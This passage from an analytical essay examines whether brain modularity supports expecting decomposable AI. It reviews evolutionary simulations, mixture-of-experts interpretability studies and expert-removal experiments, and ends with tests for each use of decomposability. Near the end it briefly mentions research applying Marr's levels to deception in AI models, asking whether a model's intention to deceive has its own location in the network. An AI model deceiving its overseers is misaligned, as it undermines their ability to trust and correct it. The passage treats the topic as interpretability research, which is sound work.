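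After 10,000 generations, the networks were no more modular than versions with randomly rearranged connections. Tosh tried smaller and larger networks, another task, different mutation rates, starting with no connections, and making connection loss permanent. Gradual evolution always got stuck at non-modular networks that small changes couldn't improve, even though a better, modular design existed. But building a network from copies of an existing module appeared workable.

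These are modules in the network sense, not specialized mechanisms for food or mates, so Tosh's result doesn't refute Cosmides and Tooby. But it is evidence against inferring that modules evolved directly from the claim that they would be more efficient.

### Which of these pressures act on a large model

Training a large language model differs from evolution in ways that weaken most of these pressures. In the main stage of training, the goal is always to predict the next token. The texts vary widely, but they arrive mixed together, so the model doesn't have to readapt to one subject after another. This is more like Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's scenario, in which one set of genes has to produce different patterns under different conditions, than like an alternating retina task. Developers later change the goal when they train the model to follow instructions or solve problems, but they do this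 in a few stages rather than thousands of cycles. A modular model might adapt faster at those stages, but a single training run has no rival models for it to outcompete.

There is little direct evidence about varying goals in gradient training. A reader of the Safety Camp posts trained some small networks to add two handwritten digits, *x* + *y*, and others to compute *ax* + *by*, with *a* and *b* changing after every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, *a* and *b* were both 1, so all the networks ended on the same task. The reader then swapped one of the digits and measured how much each network's activity changed. The score, which is lower when the change spreads less, was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals.

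This is a small effect from about four runs of each kind, and the reader wasn't satisfied with the measure. It combines changes across units, so it can't distinguish a network in which one unit changes by 2 and another not at all from one in which both change by about 1.4. Only the first network has a unit that is cut off from the digit.

Training for large models usually does include *weight decay*, a penalty on the square of each weight, but this favours spreading a signal over many connections, while a connection cost in Clune's sense favours using few. Suppose ten units carry the same signal, and a later unit needs to receive it with a total strength of 1. It could use one connection with a weight of 1, or ten with weights of 0.1. Under weight decay, the penalty is 1 for the single connection and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the ten. With a fixed penalty of 1 per connection, the totals would be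 1 and 10. This spreading may be part of the reason why Filan and colleagues often found less clustering in networks with a penalty on weight size.

The pressure for separately modifiable parts is probably weaker in training too. In evolution, a random mutation that helps with one subtask may harm another, and modules limit the harm. Gradient training estimates how every weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights together, so it can correct side effects in the same step. It also has no separate genes, since it directly changes the weights that do the computing. Engineers do have good reasons to want separately replaceable parts, and they sometimes build a model's experts by copying a trained block several times, which resembles Tosh's duplication. But that pressure acts on how people build the model, and the copies won't necessarily specialize in different subjects.

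Efficiency matters in training, since anything that lowers the loss has an advantage. One commenter suggested to the Safety Camp team that a modular solution should be easier to find, because training several small networks is easier than training one large one. The team replied that training relies only on the combined result. If one module does well and another badly, the loss is still high, and training may change the good module too. They still thought that non-modular solutions might become too hard to find as networks grow, and proposed measuring whether larger networks are more modular. The answer will depend on the measure. Daniel Filan told the team that when he and his colleagues repeated their tests on image classifiers with a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce.

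Something in ordinary training apparently kept language and reasoning separate in the models that Han and colleagues tested, and none of the arguments from evolution clearly explains what it was. One candidate is the mixture of training texts, because grammar and reasoning problems vary fairly independently in what people write. In Béna and Goodman's small networks, modules specialized less when their inputs were correlated. Researchers could test this idea by training two copies of a model, one of them on text in which certain kinds of reasoning always appear with certain grammatical forms. They could then check whether damage to one skill impairs the other more often in that copy.

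## Where the argument changes sense, and how it can be repaired

With its steps written out, the argument from brains to decomposable AI looks like this:

1. Brains are modular.
2. Some pressure made them modular.
3. The same pressure acts on AI systems.
4. So AI systems will be modular.
5. So AI systems will be decomposable.

The last step depends on an unstated premise, that modular systems are decomposable. The argument also works only if "modular" means the same thing in every line. The table below keeps the meaning fixed and shows how well the evidence supports each claim.

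| Claim | Anatomical modularity | Connectivity modularity | Functional dissociability | Informational encapsulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains are modular | Good evidence | Good evidence, though Q depends on the graph | Good evidence for some abilities | Disputed for vision, doubtful for reasoning |
| Some pressure made them so | Good evidence: long fibres are costly | Some evidence, mostly from simulations | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
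| The same pressure acts on AI | False for ordinary training | Weak at best | Unknown | Unknown |
| Modular systems are decomposable | False | False as a rule | True of removing a part, within limits | True of studying a part alone |

On the anatomical reading, the premise that brains and AI systems share a pressure fails, because ordinary training doesn't penalize the distance between two units. Even when researchers add such a penalty, the resulting map doesn't show what would fail if someone removed a cluster.

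The connectivity reading has two weak points. Weight decay in ordinary training isn't much like the connection costs that raised Q in simulated evolution. And Béna and Goodman's results show that even if large models had a high Q, their modules might be only weakly specialized.

When "modular" means dissociable, the conclusion about AI has better support than the premises meant to establish it. Han and colleagues' evidence of separable skills comes from language models themselves, and evidence from the brain adds little to it.

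Encapsulation would give the last step the strongest support, because a researcher can study an encapsulated component on its own. But Fodor denied that human reasoning is encapsulated, and a transformer's design doesn't encapsulate its components by subject.

So the senses in which brains are most clearly modular are the least useful for taking a system apart. This is easy to miss if the meaning of "modular" changes during the argument. For example, someone might argue that brains have distinct regions, that connection costs produce modular networks, that language models have modular skills, and that modules behave in isolation much as they do within the system. Some evidence supports each claim, but the claims use four different senses of "modular", so they don't form a connected argument.

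### Salatiello's brains and layers

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews work in neuroscience, evolutionary biology, engineering and AI, and concludes that modularity is a fundamental principle of intelligence in general. To support the statement that "brains are also modular", the paper cites Fodor's 1983 book, Simon's 1962 article, a 2009 study by Meunier and colleagues, and a review of the motor system by Salatiello.

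Fodor, Simon and Meunier support different claims. Fodor wrote about encapsulation, Simon about parts that interact weakly, and Meunier and colleagues about densely connected groups in graphs of brain activity. All three could be right without having found the same property in the brain.

Salatiello counts every deep network as modular because it has stacked layers. But Salatiello defines a modular system as one whose subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other, and layers are the reverse. Three fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have two million connections, none of them inside a layer. The middle layer holds half of all the connection ends and the outer layers a quarter each, so by chance 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 37.5% of the connections would fall inside layers. Q is the actual share inside layers minus the share expected by chance, so it is 0 − 0.375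 = −0.375, which is lower than the 0 obtained by putting all the units in a single group.

Layers fit another of Salatiello's ideas better, that modules receive only the information relevant to their job. In a plain stack, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, although that output may include irrelevant information. But in a transformer, a late block can still access the first block's output.

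Salatiello also gives a formal definition. A model *f* is modular if it can be rewritten as

$$f(x)=\phi\big(m_1(x),\,m_2(x),\dots,m_M(x)\big)$$

where each *m* is a module and φ combines their outputs. As it stands, every model meets this condition. We can let each "module" pass on one of the input numbers unchanged and let φ be the entire original model. Salatiello adds that modular models typically have a function that selects modules and another that combines their outputs, which rules out more, but "typically" leaves the definition itself as broad as before.

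The review usefully separates implicit modules, such as layers, from emergent ones that form during training and architectural ones that engineers design. It also separates areas of cortex, whose cells lie together, from networks of regions that may be far apart. And it acknowledges that modular networks often fail to specialize without information about how the task divides. But "implicit," "emergent" and "architectural" describe a module's origin, and a module of any origin might or might not be dissociable or encapsulated.

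Salatiello's practical proposal, which is more modest than the review's title, is to find out which functional modules the brain uses and build counterparts, such as a separate memory or perhaps a separate reasoning module. Engineers can try this without assuming that such modules would form by themselves, and language models with an added memory already make fewer false statements. The general principle is harder to assess because the review's examples of modular structure include single neurons, layers, experts, areas of cortex and even the abilities that intelligence tests measure. It is hard to think of a brain or an AI system that lacks modules in this broad sense.

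### From separate abilities to separate components

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, start from a narrower claim that has much better evidence. They distinguish *formal* linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, which is using language in the world. Functional competence requires reasoning, knowledge and social understanding.

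In people, language and knowledge of the world are doubly dissociable, meaning that each can fail without the other. The brain's language areas respond when someone reads or hears sentences, but not during arithmetic, logic puzzles or music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. Semantic dementia is close to the reverse. People with it can still speak, but they lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even when they are tested with pictures.

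On this basis, Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models will also need to be modular to succeed at real-life language use. They describe two ways to make a model modular. Engineers can join separate components, for example by letting a language model call a calculator, or they can train a single network under conditions that encourage specialized parts to form.

The meaning of "modular" changes here. The evidence from aphasia shows that human arithmetic can survive the loss of language, but not that it is encapsulated. A calculator program has a stronger kind of independence. It is encapsulated, because it uses nothing from the conversation except the sum it receives, and it is also removable. For the second route, Mahowald and colleagues mention attention heads and mixture-of-experts models, whose built-in boundaries don't guarantee either property.

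The word "need" is also too strong for the evidence. The brain is one example of a system that uses language well while keeping these abilities separate, and one example can't show that every such system must. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that a non-modular system could in theory behave the same way, and they call explicit separation "perhaps the most fail-safe path".

Their other evidence is that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had nearly human grammar but failed at tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Like other single dissociations, this one could reflect a difference in difficulty, since multiplication may be harder to learn from text than grammar is. The evidence also comes from models from 2023 and earlier. Han and colleagues' later results, from models without any dedicated reasoning module, support a weaker version of the proposal.

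Mahowald and colleagues wanted to explain what language models can do and how to improve them. They don't claim that anyone could predict a whole model from its parts, so someone who cites the paper as a reason to expect decomposable AI has to argue for that claim separately.

### Models with built-in modules

Researchers can test the last step of the argument directly on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few experts for each token, because engineers built these models with modules. If each expert handled one subject, a developer could remove the model's medical knowledge by deleting the medical experts.

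*GigaChat Family* (2025), which describes a group of Russian language models, reports evidence that seems to support this picture. Texts about sports, cooking, biology and programming formed separate clusters when researchers compared only which experts the router used most. But this could happen without any expert being dedicated to one subject. Suppose the router sends 60% of the tokens in cooking texts to expert A and 40% to expert B, and does the opposite for biology texts. The percentages would identify the subject even though both experts process both kinds of text.

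Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked at what individual experts do. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the running sum most, and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. Another language model then used the description to pick out passages where the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some experts did specialize in a subject, such as patents and law, but most handled narrower tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

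Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In most of these, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word. In sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80% of the time. This is good evidence of specialization, but they measured the experts' contributions without removing any experts, so it doesn't show what would fail without one.

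Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different view of what an expert is. They used a separate network to extract *features*, patterns of activity that ideally correspond to one concept each, and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. The 20 features of an expert with a single subject would all fall in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall in about 16.6 clusters. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so a typical expert covers a mixture of subjects that is only somewhat more coherent than chance.

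Both teams studied OLMoE-1B-7B, and part of the disagreement may come from how they chose their examples. The 20 passages in which an expert is most active could easily share a theme even if the expert's typical activity is varied. A one-sentence description would then fit those passages but poorly predict what the model would lose without the expert.

### Why experts don't match subjects

Lasy and colleagues think *load balancing* is part of the reason. Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so engineers add a penalty for uneven use. Suppose a model has eight experts and the program calculates this penalty over a batch of two documents, one about medicine and one about cooking. If all eight experts must be used, the router has to spread the medical tokens over several of them. In the next batch, the same experts may have to split tokens about law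 and football.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Routing depends on which tokens produce similar activity inside the model, and without an explicit training objective there is no reason to expect that similarity to match human categories.

Specialization by subject does appear at a smaller scale, among the neurons inside experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked these neurons in six models by how much each added to its block's output, then compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of these top neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Neurons picked at random would overlap by about 6%. But the neurons for one domain lay in experts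 that also served other domains, so the boundaries engineers had built didn't match the divisions that formed in training.

The format of a task also mattered, although few people would have proposed a module of the mind for multiple-choice questions. When Zhou and colleagues compared these questions with writing tasks that had the same kind of content or were in the same language, the lists shared only 35% of their neurons on average.

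### Removing experts and neurons

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested whether a model can handle a subject with only a small set of its experts. They trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per block, eight of them active for each token. For each subject, they kept the experts the router favoured and deleted the rest.

Wang and colleagues trained a second model, EMO, with the extra rule that all tokens in a document had to choose their experts from a shared pool, which could differ between documents. Since most documents stick to one subject, this encouraged experts to specialize by subject without labeled texts. They varied the pool size at random so that the model would work with sets of experts of any size. They also calculated load balancing over many documents at once, because otherwise it spread each document's tokens across more experts, which conflicted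 with the new rule.

| Result | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, all experts | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems, all experts | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Points lost on subject tests with 32 of 128 experts | about 10 | about 1 |
| Points lost on subject tests with 16 of 128 experts | about 15 | about 3 |

MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Losing ten points would erase more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Both models have the same architecture, but only the one with the extra rule can work well with a quarter of its experts.

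This result shows that a small set of experts is *sufficient* for a subject, but removing a dangerous skill requires the set to be *necessary*. Even if 32 experts can do biology nearly as well as the full model, the other 96 might still do it passably. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts to withhold risky biomedical knowledge, but their experiments with small sets don't test this. Testing it would require deleting the biology experts and checking that the model then fails at biology but still performs well on other subjects.

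They did run a preliminary test of changing a part, in which they trained 32 experts further as a separate model and then put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the 32 experts had done alone, so some of the benefit was lost when the other experts were present.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with deleting neurons produced a double dissociation between answering questions and writing code or solutions, rather than between subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting half of the neurons across the experts left over 90% of the original performance on question-answering tests but only 36% on writing tests. Deleting half of the experts whole left 67% on question answering and, by my arithmetic from the published averages, about 85% on writing. When Zhou and colleagues chose which neurons to keep using only writing tasks, the score on one programming test rose from 4.0 to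 66.8, while question answering fell to 80% of its original level. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions to check whether a skill had been deleted could easily be misled.

### A common cause

A defender of the argument can accept that no sense of "modular" implies another and reply that the properties still tend to occur together. Perhaps a single cause produces dense groups, separable skills and compact regions, as Bushnaq hoped when he spoke of general modularity theorems. Finding one of these properties would then be evidence for the others, though not proof.

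This is the best reply available, but how much it helps depends on how much more common a high Q is in networks with dissociable skills than in other networks. If half of all networks had dissociable skills, and 80% of those had a high Q compared with 40% of the rest, learning that a network has a high Q would raise the probability that it has dissociable skills from 50% to 67%. If the two figures were 80% and 70%, the probability would rise only to 53%.

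The common cause must also be present in the system we want to know about. Cold weather makes people wear coats and makes ponds freeze, so coats in the street are evidence of ice on the pond, but coats on workers in a refrigerated warehouse are not. If pressure to keep wiring short gave brains both compact regions and separable skills, that link would tell us very little about a language model trained without that pressure. The model's separable skills must have another cause, which may not produce compact regions or dense groups.

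So the defence needs a correlation among networks similar to the AI system in question. The dense groups must also match the sets of neurons used for each skill, since a network could have dense groups and separable skills while the neurons for each skill were scattered over all the groups. The evidence from small networks is mixed. A high Q sometimes went with specialized units in Clune and colleagues' simulations, but with mixed selectivity in the networks that Sheeran and colleagues describe.

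Nobody seems to have shown the correlation in large language models. Han and colleagues measured how separately skills fail in six models, and a researcher could calculate Q for the same six. But with six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a convincing study would need many more models.

It would also need measures that don't overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with a disproportionate share of a domain's neurons tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with typical correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. But their score for a neuron partly depends on how often the router uses that neuron's expert, and when they corrected for this, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

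### Three repairs

One repair is to use "modular" in a single sense throughout. If that sense is dissociability, the argument would be that people's skills can fail separately because people learned many loosely related skills, that language models also learn many such skills, and that developers will therefore be able to remove one skill without much harm to the rest. This version is consistent, and its conclusion already has some support. But the claim that learning many loosely related skills makes them separable is a guess, and the conclusion is much narrower. It does not help a researcher understand a part or predict the whole.

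Another repair is to add and test a *bridging premise*, a claim that links one sense to another. In *EMO*, for example, the premise is that if the tokens of each document have to share a pool of experts, a small set of experts will be enough for each subject. Each premise needs its own experiment and is supported only under the conditions tested. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a model with 14 billion weights, far smaller than the largest current ones. They also introduced the sharing rule late in the training of an ordinary model. That model showed some signs of modularity, but training with the rule from the start worked better, so developers may not be able to add this property to an existing model with only a little extra training.

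The last repair is to leave the brain out of the premises and measure the AI system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend borrowing neuroscience's methods. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which cover what a system computes, by what procedure, and with which physical parts. A cash register, for example, adds prices, may do so by adding decimal digits and carrying, and may be built from gears or chips. When they apply these levels to deception in AI, they leave open whether a model's intention to deceive has its own location or is spread through the network, rather than inferring the answer from the brain.

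For a model that already exists, this is the best of the three repairs, because the evidence is about the system the developer wants to change. Its main drawback is that the results can go out of date. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at the first and last saved stages of pre-training, the main stage of training on text, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.34 in one model and 0.45 in another. After developers had trained models on example answers, later stages of training barely changed the ranking. A map of a nearly finished model may therefore stay accurate, while one from early in training probably won't. Developers also can't learn much from measurement about a design that nobody has built yet, which is where an argument from brains would have been most useful.

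The right measurement depends on what a researcher wants to do with the parts. Predicting the whole from them is the most demanding use, because parts can interact. If removing either of two parts lowers a system's score by 5 points, removing both might lower it by 10, or by 40 if each part had been making up for the loss of the other.

| Use of decomposability | Sense it needs | Test that would show it |
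|---|---|---|
| Understanding a part by studying it alone | Informational encapsulation | Hold the part's proper input fixed, vary other information that ought to matter, and check that its activity doesn't change. |
| Removing a part | Functional dissociability | Delete the part, check that the skill fails in every format, and check that other skills survive. |
| Changing or replacing a part | Functional dissociability, plus an output that the other parts can still use | Put the new part into the full system, check that the intended change appears, and check that other skills keep their scores. |
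| Predicting the whole from its parts | None of the four is enough. Encapsulation helps, but the researcher also needs a correct account of how the parts combine. | Write down predictions for new inputs and for several changes at once, then run the system and compare. |
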